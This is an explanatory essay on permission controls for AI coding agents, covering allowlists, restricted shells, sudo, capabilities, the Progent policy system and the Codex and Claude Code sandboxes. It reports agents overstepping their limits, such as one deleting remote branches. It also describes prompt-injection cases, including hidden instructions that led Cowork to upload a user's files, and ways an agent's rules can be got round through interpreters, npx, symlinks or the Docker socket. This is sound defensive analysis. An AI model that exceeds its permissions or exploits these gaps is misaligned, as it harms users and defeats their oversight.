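Approving a program by its path is safe only if the folder's permissions are restricted, since anyone who can write to the folder can replace the program. App Control for Business, Microsoft's main allowlisting system for Windows, therefore checks when a program starts that only administrators can write to its path. Administrators can turn this check off, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, which uses the system's former name. ShellPlan requires a program to be outside the workspace for the same reason.

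A publisher rule needs little upkeep, but it allows everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known security flaws. App Control can narrow the rule to one program and a minimum version. A hash rule is the most exact but takes the most work to maintain. Someone has to add the hash of each new version before it can run, and remove old hashes to block versions with known flaws.

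Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who manages many servers. The administrator trusts the suppliers of the hardware, operating system and antivirus software, so publisher rules cover their programs, including later updates. The servers also run one unsigned program written in-house. The administrator approves that program by its hash, which is practical because it rarely changes.

### Programs that change every few minutes

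The programs a coding agent creates are much harder to put on an allowlist. Suppose an agent compiles a C program, runs it, fixes a bug and compiles it again. The new build has a new hash, nobody has signed it, and it is in a folder the agent can write to. An allowlist based on hashes or publishers would block it. A path rule for the build folder would allow it, but would also allow any other program that ended up there.

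Allowlisting products handle frequent changes by letting an administrator designate a *trusted updater*, such as the software that installs security patches. Whatever the updater installs joins the list automatically. If a developer made the compiler a trusted updater, the list would admit anything the agent compiled. Doing the same with npm would admit any package the agent installed, whoever wrote it.

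Path rules also don't suit many of the developer's tools, because the tools are in folders that the user can write to. Version managers usually install Python and Node.js in the user's home directory, and npm keeps a project's own tools inside the workspace. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Prevention* (2019), part of a public reference on attacks and defences, recommends blocking programs and scripts in such folders, which would stop most of the day's work on a developer's machine.

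Program identity is still useful for stable tools that an administrator installed, such as git. When a person approves `git status`, the software could record which file `git` resolves to and request approval again if the name later resolves to a different file. This check would have caught the substitute in Wang's test and would rarely cause a prompt. It wouldn't have prevented the commit that included too much, because the real git ran the hook.

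### What an approved program does next

An allowlist determines whether a program may start. AppLocker, an older allowlisting system for Windows, doesn't control what a program does once it starts, according to Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker*. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to examine each program thoroughly before allowing it.

Approving a program by its path, signature or hash may be enough for a calculator. But an interpreter such as Python runs code from somewhere else, and its path, signature and hash are the same whether that code counts words or deletes a database. Build tools also run commands from a project's files, debuggers start the program being examined, and many text editors can open a shell. Security researchers keep public catalogues of such programs, including GTFOBins for Unix and LOLBAS for Windows.

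The obvious remedy is to list scripts too, and some products can do this. Sedgewick and colleagues note that others can only permit or block a whole class of scripts, such as all JavaScript. These products generally block a class by blocking its interpreter.

Scripts are harder to control than programs because the operating system starts only the interpreter, which then reads the script as it would a data file. AppLocker can control a script only if the interpreter checks with AppLocker before running it and enforces the result. PowerShell does this, but Perl doesn't, and neither does Microsoft Office when it runs macros. Microsoft's list of the script types that AppLocker can control also doesn't include Python or JavaScript run in Node.js. So for much of the code that coding agents write, AppLocker can allow or block the interpreter but not individual scripts.

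Microsoft's *AppLocker* documentation describes the system as an extra layer of defence, "not considered a defensible Windows security feature", and recommends App Control where an organisation needs robust protection. According to Microsoft's PowerShell documentation, AppLocker will now receive only security fixes.

### A list of legitimate programs to block

App Control is stronger, but an interpreter on its list can still run code that isn't on the list. Microsoft therefore maintains recommended block rules for legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around an allowlist. *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (2025), by a Microsoft employee who posts as paulberg, gives PowerShell and the build tool MSBuild as examples and advises blocking such programs unless the business absolutely needs them.

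Governments have also adopted the list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) urged administrators to test the rules and apply them to unused programs. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures, includes the list at maturity levels 2 and 3, according to Microsoft.

The block rules are a deny list inside an allowlist, so they miss any program that should be blocked but isn't listed. Administrators also have to update the list as programs change. Paulberg describes a utility whose older versions should be blocked because of a problem that the latest version fixes. A rule that checks only the publisher would allow the old versions as well as the new one.

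The exception for programs that people need also matters, because the list works best for people who would never have run the programs on it. An accountant can probably work for years without MSBuild, so blocking it does no harm, but a developer may use it every hour. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* explains that even Smart App Control, a version of the technology that Windows turns off by default on company-managed computers, leaves out a few of the recommended blocks for compatibility.

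### Restricted shells

Unix administrators had the same difficulty when they tried to limit a user to a few commands. A *restricted shell* is an ordinary shell with some features turned off. In Bash's restricted mode, the user can't change directory, alter PATH or replace the shell with another program. The user also can't run a program by giving its location, so only programs in the directories listed in PATH are available. If the administrator sets PATH to a directory with five programs in it, the user should be able to run only those five and the shell's built-in commands.

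When the user of a restricted shell runs a shell script, Bash starts another shell for it and lifts the restrictions there, which weakens them considerably. This exception presumably lets an administrator provide scripts that do more than the user could do directly, but it is safe only if the user can't write or change a script.

GNU therefore describes restricted mode as only one part of a restricted environment and lists several further precautions. A coding agent would have trouble with nearly all of them:

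| GNU's advice | What a coding agent needs |
|---|---|
| Put only a few verified commands in PATH, and be wary of any that can open a shell | Interpreters, build tools and the project's own programs |
| Start the user in a directory where they can't write | A workspace where it can edit files |
| Don't let the restricted shell run shell scripts | The project's build and test scripts |
| Clear environment variables that change how commands behave | Variables that select compilers, settings and test databases |

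Even if an agent worked inside a restricted shell, `npm test` would start a new `/bin/sh` to run the test script in `package.json`, and the first shell's settings would not restrict the new one.

According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells*, people rarely use these shells because they are hard to set up correctly. GNU recommends stronger isolation on modern systems, such as jails, zones or containers, which limit what a process can reach rather than which commands a user can type.

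### Controlling what a program starts

Sudo has three options that address parts of this problem. One is a *file digest*, a hash of the program that an administrator adds to a sudoers rule. Sudo refuses to run the file if its contents no longer match the hash, although a user who can write to the file may still be able to replace it after sudo checks it and before sudo runs it. The administrator has to update the digest whenever the program changes, and a digest of `make` doesn't detect a different Makefile.

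Sudo's *noexec* option stops a permitted program from starting others. ATO Pathways' *Ensure Privileged Escalated Commands Cannot Execute Other Commands*, a rule for securing Linux systems, recommends it so that users can't reach a shell through a permitted command. The option suits a program that displays a log file, but `make` would be useless under it because `make` works by running other programs. It also doesn't limit what a program does by itself, so a permitted Python script could still delete a directory.

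The *intercept* option is more flexible. When a permitted program tries to start another, sudo checks the second command against the sudoers rules and can block it. Sudo (2021), a post on the project's blog, shows sudo letting a user start a root shell and then blocking a command typed in it.

The post also describes some surprising side effects. With shells forbidden, sudo blocked an attempt to list a directory from inside the text editor vi, because vi runs `ls` through a shell. Most programs start other commands this way, so a ban on shells stops nearly all such commands. Turning on intercept also broke one administrative tool, which opens the password file in an editor, even before any restrictions were added.

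A similar check would improve a coding agent's saved rules because it is the best way so far to handle a permitted program that starts another. For `npm test`, it would examine the second shell, then Node.js, then anything that Node.js started. It would run on each command's argument list, after the shell had processed the text, so there would be no parser mismatch.

But the user would need a rule for every program that the tests start, and a large build can use dozens. The check can also detect that the tests are about to run `node test.js`, but not what `test.js` will do. If the user has allowed `node`, the script runs, and the check applies only to any other programs it starts.

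### Limiting the interpreter

An interpreter can also restrict untrusted scripts, as PowerShell does. On a computer with an App Control policy, PowerShell makes all its features available to scripts that the policy trusts. It runs everything else in *Constrained Language Mode*, which keeps most ordinary commands but blocks much of the access that scripts normally have to the underlying system. An administrator can therefore keep PowerShell on the allowlist without also approving every script it might run.

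This is better than banning the interpreter because it limits the code that nobody has reviewed. An agent's PowerShell commands on such a machine would presumably run in the constrained mode even if the user had saved a rule allowing all of them.

Microsoft warns that the mode can also make it difficult to find out why a script failed. An agent that receives an unclear error might spend a long time changing correct code. To make failures easier to diagnose, PowerShell 7.4 added an audit mode, which logs what the restrictions would have blocked but lets the script continue.

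Someone also has to decide which scripts to trust. Microsoft publishes instructions for allowing the scripts of its own security product, Defender for Endpoint, to run with all of PowerShell's features. It recommends identifying them by publisher and warns against path rules for folders that users can write to. An organisation that finds this too much work can turn script enforcement off, which removes many of the limits.

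Like AppLocker's control of scripts, the approach works only if the interpreter supports it. PowerShell's developers built it to check the Windows policy. Somebody would have to do similar work for each language an agent uses, and then decide how much to restrict. A test suite often needs to start programs, open network connections and load compiled libraries, so a mode strict enough to stop an attacker might also prevent the tests from running.

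### What a rule for `python` approves

These difficulties are worse for a coding agent because it can both write code and run it. Suppose a person lets an agent edit files in the workspace and has saved the rule `python *`. Together, these permissions let the agent write any Python program and run it without asking, so the rule allows anything that Python can do from the user's account. It also allows the agent to run any code in the project that strangers wrote.

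`npm run *` is only slightly narrower, because it approves every script in `package.json`, including any the agent adds by editing the file. A rule for one entry, such as `npm run lint`, has the same weakness as a rule for `npm test`.

`npx` is broader still, because it can fetch a package from the public npm registry and run it. Anthropic lists it among the tools that execute their arguments as a command. A user who saves `npx *` after approving a well-known code formatter has also approved packages published to the registry later.

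Administrators of allowlists try to prevent people who can write to a folder from also deciding what runs from it. App Control's path check enforces this separation. A saved rule that allows an interpreter such as Python removes it, because the interpreter does whatever the script tells it to do. The person who saved the rule usually doesn't notice, because it names a program they trust.

Identifying Python more exactly wouldn't help. Even if the software checked Python's path, signature and hash before every run, the same script would still delete the same files. Likewise, workspaces A and B in the `make clean` example use the same `make`, so approving a program fails the test of running the same words in a different workspace as badly as approving the exact text does.

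### Whether developers can do without interpreters

A developer could fairly call this advice useless. Microsoft can tell an office to block PowerShell, but a Python programmer can't work without Python, and neither can an agent helping one.

The objection is right about banning interpreters, but that doesn't mean every script should run without a prompt and with all of the user's access. For a script that rarely changes, such as one that formats the source code, the software could store a digest with the approval and prompt again only when the script changes. This works well if the script is short and doesn't load other files from the workspace.

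Approving one version of a program doesn't work for a test suite, because the agent keeps editing the tests and the code they call. Asking the person to read each new version wouldn't help much, since people will stop reading carefully after the first few.

For this kind of work, I think the developer should be able to approve the interpreter, but should treat the approval as permission to run arbitrary code. The developer should then decide which files, credentials and parts of the network that code can reach. GNU's advice to use containers supports this approach. Anyone who saves `python *` without such limits should be willing to let the agent do anything they could do themselves from the same account.

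### Where the comparison with managed computers fails

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlisting mainly for computers that an organisation manages centrally and uses for consistent work. They expect it to need dedicated staff and consider it generally infeasible on standalone machines in homes and small offices. Many developers who use coding agents have such machines. Even in a large company with a security team, developers install new tools and build new programs much more often than other employees do. Allowlists were therefore a poor fit for software development before coding agents existed, which partly explains why they fit the agents poorly.

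Allowlists are also designed mainly for a different threat, unfamiliar software such as malware that arrives in an email. A coding agent can do serious damage with programs that belong on any developer's list. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent deleted remote branches, which requires only git. An allowlist could therefore work perfectly and still miss most of what an overeager or mistaken agent gets wrong.

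Restricted shells and sudo usually separate people with different authority. An operator who may read the logs as root has their own account and can't edit the sudoers file. A coding agent usually runs under the user's account, so unless something else limits it, a program it starts can change any file the user can, possibly including the one that stores the saved rules. The operator's duties are also fairly stable, which gives the administrator time to write and test a rule for each one, whereas an agent may need a database tool one day and an image converter the next.

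In one respect, a coding agent's allowlist is easier to manage than a company's, because the person who can approve an exception is often present. Sedgewick and colleagues describe an allowlisting mode that asks the user, or sometimes an administrator, whether to run a program that isn't on the list, and coding agents already work this way. An agent can therefore start with a shorter list than a company could impose on its staff, since a missing entry leads to a prompt instead of a call to the help desk. This advantage disappears when the agent runs unattended overnight, and it shrinks each time the person answers a prompt by saving a rule that allows another interpreter.

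## Approving named operations with typed arguments

A coding agent can do part of its work without writing shell commands. The harness offers a fixed set of operations, such as "edit this file" or "fetch a page from this domain", and the model chooses one and fills in its arguments. The arguments are *typed*, meaning each has a declared kind, such as a path, a hostname or a number. A person can then approve edits to files in `docs/`, and the software can check the path in each later request. No shell reads the request, so there is no parser mismatch or shell expansion.

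### Older systems that offer a few operations

SSH is the usual way to connect to a remote Unix machine. Its server, documented in OpenBSD's *sshd*, normally runs whatever command the client sends. An account's owner can instead attach a *forced command* to a login key. If the forced command is `uptime`, anyone who connects with that key learns how long the machine has been running, whatever command they send. Another option turns off SSH's other features for the same key.

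Many useful jobs need an argument, so the server saves the client's request in a variable that the forced command can read. An administrator who adds that variable after a program's name approves the program with any arguments, just as a sudoers rule does when it lists no arguments. A small script that compares the request with a list of known jobs is safer.

The git project supplies a checker of this kind, git-shell, for servers that host repositories. It accepts only the requests that git sends to push, fetch or download an archive, each with a repository path, and any extra commands the administrator has installed. Unlike a restricted shell, which is a full shell with some features turned off, git-shell allows almost nothing by default. A push can still trigger hooks on the server, but it can't add or change them.

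Sudo has an operation for editing files. An administrator who lets someone run an editor as root has also let them open a root shell from inside it. Miller (2004), in *safe editing with sudo*, announced an alternative called sudoedit. The rule `millert server=sudoedit /etc/motd` lets the user millert edit one file, the message that people see when they log in. A copy of the sudo manual, *SUDO(8)* in the BSD System Manager's Manual, gives the steps:

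1. Sudo makes a temporary copy of the file that belongs to the user.
2. It runs an editor on the copy, with only the user's own authority.
3. If the user changed the copy, sudo writes it back over the original and deletes it.

The user can still open a shell from the editor, but it won't be a root shell. But how much the approval allows also depends on what the file affects. Someone who can edit a script that root runs every night can soon do anything that root can.

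### A compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it because the system checked the compiler's permission to write there, which the user didn't have.

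No simple check in the compiler would have solved this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two options. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators.

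Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't specify which to use for each file. The remedy was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file but couldn't give it one for the billing file, because they wouldn't have one.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Mark Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this principle "no designation without authority". The opposite is *ambient authority*, which a program uses without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it supplies a path but no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails according to the permissions the program already has. An agent's shell command likewise supplies only names, and it runs with all the permissions of the user's account.

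Ordinary Unix can pass access directly in some cases. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* solve Hardy's problem by having a separate program open the debugging file and hand it to the compiler already open. The shell does the same with `results.txt` when a user runs `npm test > results.txt`. But npm can also open any other file the user can, so the redirection doesn't confine it.

A coding agent is much like Hardy's compiler, because it acts for the user but takes names from files and web pages that other people wrote. Capabilities would help if an attacker had to name a file that the agent had no capability for. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack, because an attacker can sometimes influence what the deputy does with its authority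 without explicitly naming anything. They found restrictions on programs that would prevent the remaining attacks, but these rule out nearly all practical programs. They also developed methods that track where each value came from.

This gap matters a lot for prompt injection. If a user gives the agent access to one source file, an injected instruction can still cause the agent to make a harmful change to that file, because the capability limits where the agent can write but not what it writes.

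### Granting access by choosing a file

The file picker follows the capability principle. In systems that isolate applications, a user who picks a photo can give the application access to only that photo. The user doesn't need a separate permission prompt, because they had to choose the photo anyway.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea to cameras, location and other resources. The operating system provides buttons that applications can include in their own screens, and clicking the camera button gives the application one picture. The system accepts a click only after the button has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't move a button under the user's finger at the last moment.

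The design fitted phone applications well. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android applications and found that 62% of their 143 uses of sensitive resources directly followed something the user did. Only five applications needed full permanent access. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that applications shouldn't have access before the user pressed the relevant button. The survey sample was 83% men, so it may not represent all users.

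One objection is that an application can disguise what a click means. A malicious game could use location buttons as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board. Roesner and colleagues concede this but reply that attackers can also trick people into accepting ordinary prompts, which users learn to click through.

Another objection is that some accesses don't follow a click, such as when an application handles incoming text messages. A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, recommends authorising background uses separately. Accesses without a click are a much bigger problem for coding agents, which do most of their work in the background. Someone who asks for a bug fix doesn't want to pick each file the agent reads, and often doesn't know which files matter.

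Claude Code has something like a picker. A user can attach a file to a request by mentioning it with `@`, unless a deny rule blocks it. Starting the agent in a project directory is a similar but much broader choice, since it gives the agent access to every file there that no rule protects.

### Path and domain rules

Claude Code has path rules for files that the user doesn't choose individually. For example, `Edit(docs/**)` covers files at any depth inside `docs/` and applies to all the built-in editing tools. Such a rule does better than `make clean` on several of the four tests. An edit to `docs/guide.md` changes that file whatever the workspace's Makefile contains. The model also has few ways to word the request, and the editing tool itself doesn't need to start other programs.

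People can misread paths too. In Claude Code's rules, a path that begins with one slash starts from a directory associated with the settings file, and only a double slash means the root of the disk. A user who adds `Read(/secrets/**)` as a deny rule in their personal settings protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's `secrets` folder. Claude Code also checks paths only against Edit and Read rules, so it accepts a deny rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it.

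Some differences between allow and deny rules are deliberate. `Edit(src/**)` as an allow rule covers only the `src` directory at the top of the current directory, while the same pattern as a deny rule covers any `src` directory at any depth. A user who expects the other meaning will probably get an extra prompt or refusal rather than an unapproved edit.

Anthropic lets users approve web pages by hostname. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers that host but not its subdomains, which need a rule for `*.example.com`. A rule for `example.*` covers `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because an asterisk in that position can't match a dot. This keeps a stranger from registering a domain that falls within the rule. The software compares only the hostname, so the order of options and the choice between `http` and `https` don't matter, although they do in patterns for `curl`.

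A hostname is still a coarse unit of approval. GitHub hosts projects by millions of people, and a rule for `github.com` doesn't limit whose text the agent reads there.

### When a path leads to another file

A path can also name one file and reach another through a symbolic link. As noted earlier, Claude Code requires an allow rule to match both the link and its target, while a deny rule needs to match only one. Suppose a user allows reads in `./project` and denies reads in `~/.ssh`, which holds login keys. The rules then work like this:

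| Requested path | File it reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `./project/notes.md` | The same file | The allow rule matches |
| `./project/key` | `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | The deny rule matches |
| `./project/manual` | A file outside both directories | Neither rule matches |
| A link outside both directories | `./project/notes.md` | Neither rule matches |

The last case can cause a needless prompt, because the user did allow the file itself. That seems a minor inconvenience compared with letting a link in a downloaded repository extend an approval to the rest of the disk.

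Claude Code is stricter about edits. If the requested path is a link, the editing tools refuse to write and direct the model to the target. The model then has to name the real file, which gives the person a chance to see it. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz reported that links could make approval prompts misleading and advised vendors to resolve links before asking for approval.

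According to Debian's copy of the manual, sudoedit goes further by refusing to edit links. Unless the user is root, it also refuses files in any directory that the user can write to. Without these rules, someone who controls a directory could wait for sudoedit to check a file, then replace the file with a link before the edit. sudo-rs, a version of sudo written in Rust, refuses links too. A coding agent can't adopt the directory rule, because it needs to edit files in a workspace that it can write to.

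### Policies over a tool's arguments

Agents can also use tools from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for other programs, called servers, to offer tools to a model. In Claude Code, the rule `mcp__github__get_*` allows every tool whose name begins with `get_` on a server called `github`. An allow rule has to name the server exactly, so it can't cover a server with a different name that the user adds later. But the server's author chooses the tool names, and the rule doesn't ensure that a tool whose name begins with `get_` only reads data.

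Allow rules for MCP tools also ignore the arguments. A rule that allows a messaging tool covers any message to any recipient, even though the recipient is a separate argument that software could easily check.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks the arguments in calls. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule matches.

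A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker might control. It can then propose changes as the work proceeds. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent uses a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold, to check whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one did not, across every possible argument. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the agent needs a broader policy, which the user must approve. When the agent later learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, Progent can restrict the recipient to `alice` without asking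 the user, because this only narrows the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks, such as banking and email, in which the data contains injected instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, even though the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from giving the agent few permissions at the start. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make after the first policy.

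These results are encouraging for tools with narrow functions, but AgentDojo doesn't test software development. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, which Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell apart.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. It also warns that a hostile tool result could cause an update to relax the limits. The solver would identify such an update as an expansion, but this helps only if the reviewer recognises the problem.

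### A typed operation beside a shell

Path and domain rules limit a coding agent much less when it also has a shell. Anthropic warns that restricting the agent's fetching tool doesn't by itself prevent network access, because an agent with shell permission can reach any address with `curl` or another program. Similarly, a rule that limits the editing tool to `docs/` doesn't stop a Python script from changing other files.

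Treating the shell as another typed tool doesn't solve this, because its main argument is the text of a command and a condition on that argument is still a text pattern. Claude Code ignores a parameter rule such as `Bash(command:rm *)` because a compound command could get around it. Progent also has a mode that users can add without changing the agent, but that mode can't control built-in tools that bypass MCP, which in many coding agents would include the shell.

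Typed approvals are more useful if shell commands still require separate approval. An approval for edits in `docs/` is easy to understand, and it can spare the user many routine prompts while still letting them decide about each unusual command. If the user has allowed every shell command, the `docs/` approval may still guide an overeager agent, but it won't stop an attacker.

Few projects seem to set limits on their agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports permission limits in fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories. The figure is rough because it rests on only 31 confirmed cases and an unreliable detection method. Public repositories also don't show most developers' personal settings.

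Removing the shell would make the typed limits stronger, but an agent needs to run the code it writes. A "run tests" operation could replace `npm test`, but if the agent can also edit `package.json`, it can change what the operation runs, just as it could with a saved rule for `npm test`. A set of operations therefore limits an agent reliably only if none of them runs code that the agent can change using another. Operations that read, search and edit files can meet that condition, but those that build and test a project usually can't.

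Claude Code can apply domain rules to shell commands through its sandbox. A rule that allows fetching from a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, so someone who meant to let the agent read a site's pages may also have let its shell commands send data there.

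## Setting limits with a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a command can do, so a person can approve commands that nobody has written yet. In effect, they approve any command that writes only to a particular directory and contacts only particular hosts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes the agent as working within "the boundary you already approved".

In Wang's notation, $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects that command $c$ has when the machine is in state $\sigma$. If $L$ is the set of effects within the limits, a working sandbox makes this true for every command in every state:

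$$E(c,\sigma) \subseteq L$$

The sandbox blocks any effect outside $L$. But an approval covers a command $c$ only if the command's effects fall within $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$, the effects the person permitted for that command. Staying inside $L$ guarantees this only if the person would accept every effect in $L$ from that command. For `make clean` in a writable workspace, $L$ includes deleting the source code, which the person probably wouldn't accept.

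### How the operating system enforces the limits

To change a file or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either carries out the request or refuses it. A sandbox adds rules that the kernel applies to one process and every process it starts.

On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system. Seatbelt relies on a policy module inside the kernel, and Apple also uses it to confine background services that run as root (Malwarebytes, 2021). Codex starts each command through the `sandbox-exec` program, with a profile that matches the limits the user selected.

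On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, which restricts what a command can see of the machine. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct network connection, and its writes to protected files fail as if the disk were read-only. Both agents can add seccomp, a kernel filter on system calls. Claude Code uses it to block local sockets, through which a command could get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Codex also has Landlock, another Linux mechanism for restricting processes, as a compatibility fallback.

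Suppose a sandboxed agent runs `npm test`. The second shell, Node.js and `test.js` all inherit the sandbox's limits, even though no checker examined their argument lists. If one of them tries to delete a file in the user's home directory, the kernel blocks it. The same would happen if the model used `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program, because each has to go through the kernel to delete the file. A sandbox therefore passes two of the tests that most text rules fail. It treats commands with the same effect alike, however they are worded, and its limits still apply when a permitted program starts another.

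Network limits need an extra component. Claude Code sends a command's traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each connection's hostname against a list of allowed domains. A tool that doesn't use the proxy can't connect at all, even to an allowed host.

### Checking the object instead of its name

In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel describes building Janus, a sandbox that made its decisions in an ordinary program outside the kernel. When a confined program tried to open a file, a kernel module paused the program and sent the details to Janus. Janus checked the file's name against a policy and sent back a decision, and the kernel then opened the file or returned an error.

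To compare names, Janus had to determine which file a path such as `../foo` referred to. At first it resolved paths itself and sometimes got them wrong, because symbolic links complicate the answer and two processes can have different root directories. Janus was later changed to have the kernel resolve the name in the confined process's context. A similar problem arose because Janus kept its own record of each network connection's type. The record could become outdated, and nobody noticed this for several years, although experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it. Garfinkel concluded that a monitor should never duplicate the operating system's work if it can get the answer from the operating system instead.

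The result of a permission check can become wrong before it is used, even if it was correct at first. Watson (2013), in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility*, recalls earlier work showing that attackers could easily exploit this gap in tools that wrap system calls. Watson's framework for FreeBSD runs the check inside the kernel, just before the kernel writes. The check receives the kernel's record of the open file instead of a path, and the kernel keeps that record locked until the write is finished. Apple's sandbox is one of the policy modules built on this framework.

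A coding agent's text rules repeat Janus's first mistake even further from the actual file access, which leads to mismatches between how the rules and the shell parse a command. With a sandbox, nobody has to predict what the shell will do, because the kernel checks the requests that result after the shell has interpreted the command.

Checks like those in Watson's framework can restrict which file a program may write to, but not what it writes. The framework doesn't pass the data to the policy, because the program could still change that data after the check.

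Limits on hosts are weaker than limits on files because they still depend partly on names. Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that the command supplies and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a command may be able to reach hosts outside the list. Codex looks up a hostname's address before it allows a connection, to keep commands away from private networks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk that the hostname will point to a different address just after the check, but doesn't eliminate it.

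Garfinkel also warned about indirect routes, such as a program getting another process to do something it couldn't do itself. The same problem arises with Docker, which runs software in containers. If a user lets sandboxed commands contact Docker's control socket, the commands can use Docker to act on the host machine, outside the sandbox.

### The default limits in Codex and Claude Code

The documented defaults for local work differ considerably between Codex (mid-2026) and Claude Code (October 2026):

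| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary directories | The workspace, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds |
| Network | Off | No hosts allowed at first; in manual mode it asks about each new one |
| Protected inside the workspace | All of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, and the hooks and configuration in `.git` |

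The last row matters for `make clean` in workspace A, where the Makefile deletes `src/` and `.git/`. With Codex's defaults, the command could delete the source code but not the local history, so the user could recover any committed work. Claude Code protects only parts of `.git`, so the command could presumably delete most of the history too.

Codex's stricter rule has a drawback. An ordinary `git commit` writes to `.git`, so it presumably has to run outside the sandbox, and any hook the commit triggers would then run outside the sandbox too.

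Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user protects them. The sandbox applies only to shell commands. The built-in editing and web tools follow permission rules. The user's hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

A user who turns the sandbox on can keep the usual prompts or choose auto-allow mode, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking. Deny rules still apply in that mode, as do ask rules for particular commands, such as `git push *`. Oddly, auto-allow means that a user in manual mode gets a prompt when Claude edits a file with the editing tool, but not when a shell command rewrites the same file.

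The agents also respond differently when the sandbox isn't available. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, though a setting makes it exit instead. OpenAI says that Codex's newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, make the agent refuse to run a command if the machine can't enforce the policy. Refusing is better for anyone who has stopped reading prompts because they believe the sandbox is on.

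### How many prompts sandboxing removes

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic's staff may not work the way other developers do, and the figure doesn't measure mistakes or attacks. Still, a reduction that large is plausible because most commands a coding agent runs only need to read and write project files.

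It is less clear which prompts disappeared. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Suppose a person would have seen 100 prompts, approved 93 and refused 7. If the sandbox removed 84 prompts regardless of how the person would have answered, about six of the seven refused commands would now run, though inside the limits. If it removed only prompts the person would have approved, the remaining 16 would still include all seven they would have refused. The 84% and 93% figures come from different groups of users, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

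### Whether the limits represent consent

A limit on what an agent can affect is easier to understand than a list of command patterns, and it stays accurate for longer. For example, "the agent can write only in this project" is still true after an hour of editing. But a person who accepts the limit hasn't consented to everything the agent could do within it.

An overeager agent can delete `src/` to clear up a confusing error and still stay within the sandbox's limits. OpenAI partly addresses this by recommending write access only in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere. It also advises users to commit often so that they can roll back changes.

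A sandbox can also set finer limits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can attach a folder so that the agent can read and change files but not delete them. That would protect `src/` from deletion, but it would also stop `make clean` from deleting `build/`, because a limit based on the kind of effect can't distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. The agent could also still overwrite a file with nonsense.

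Network limits have a similar gap, because an allowed host can do many things with the data it receives. An outside researcher reported a case to Anthropic in which hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work, so the proxy correctly let it through. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry that session's access token. The company now thinks of allowing a domain as granting every function available there, which seems right. A user who allows `github.com` so that an agent can download a library probably hasn't thought of it that way.

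File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out any file it can read. Without file limits, it can alter the system to give itself network access, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the sandbox.

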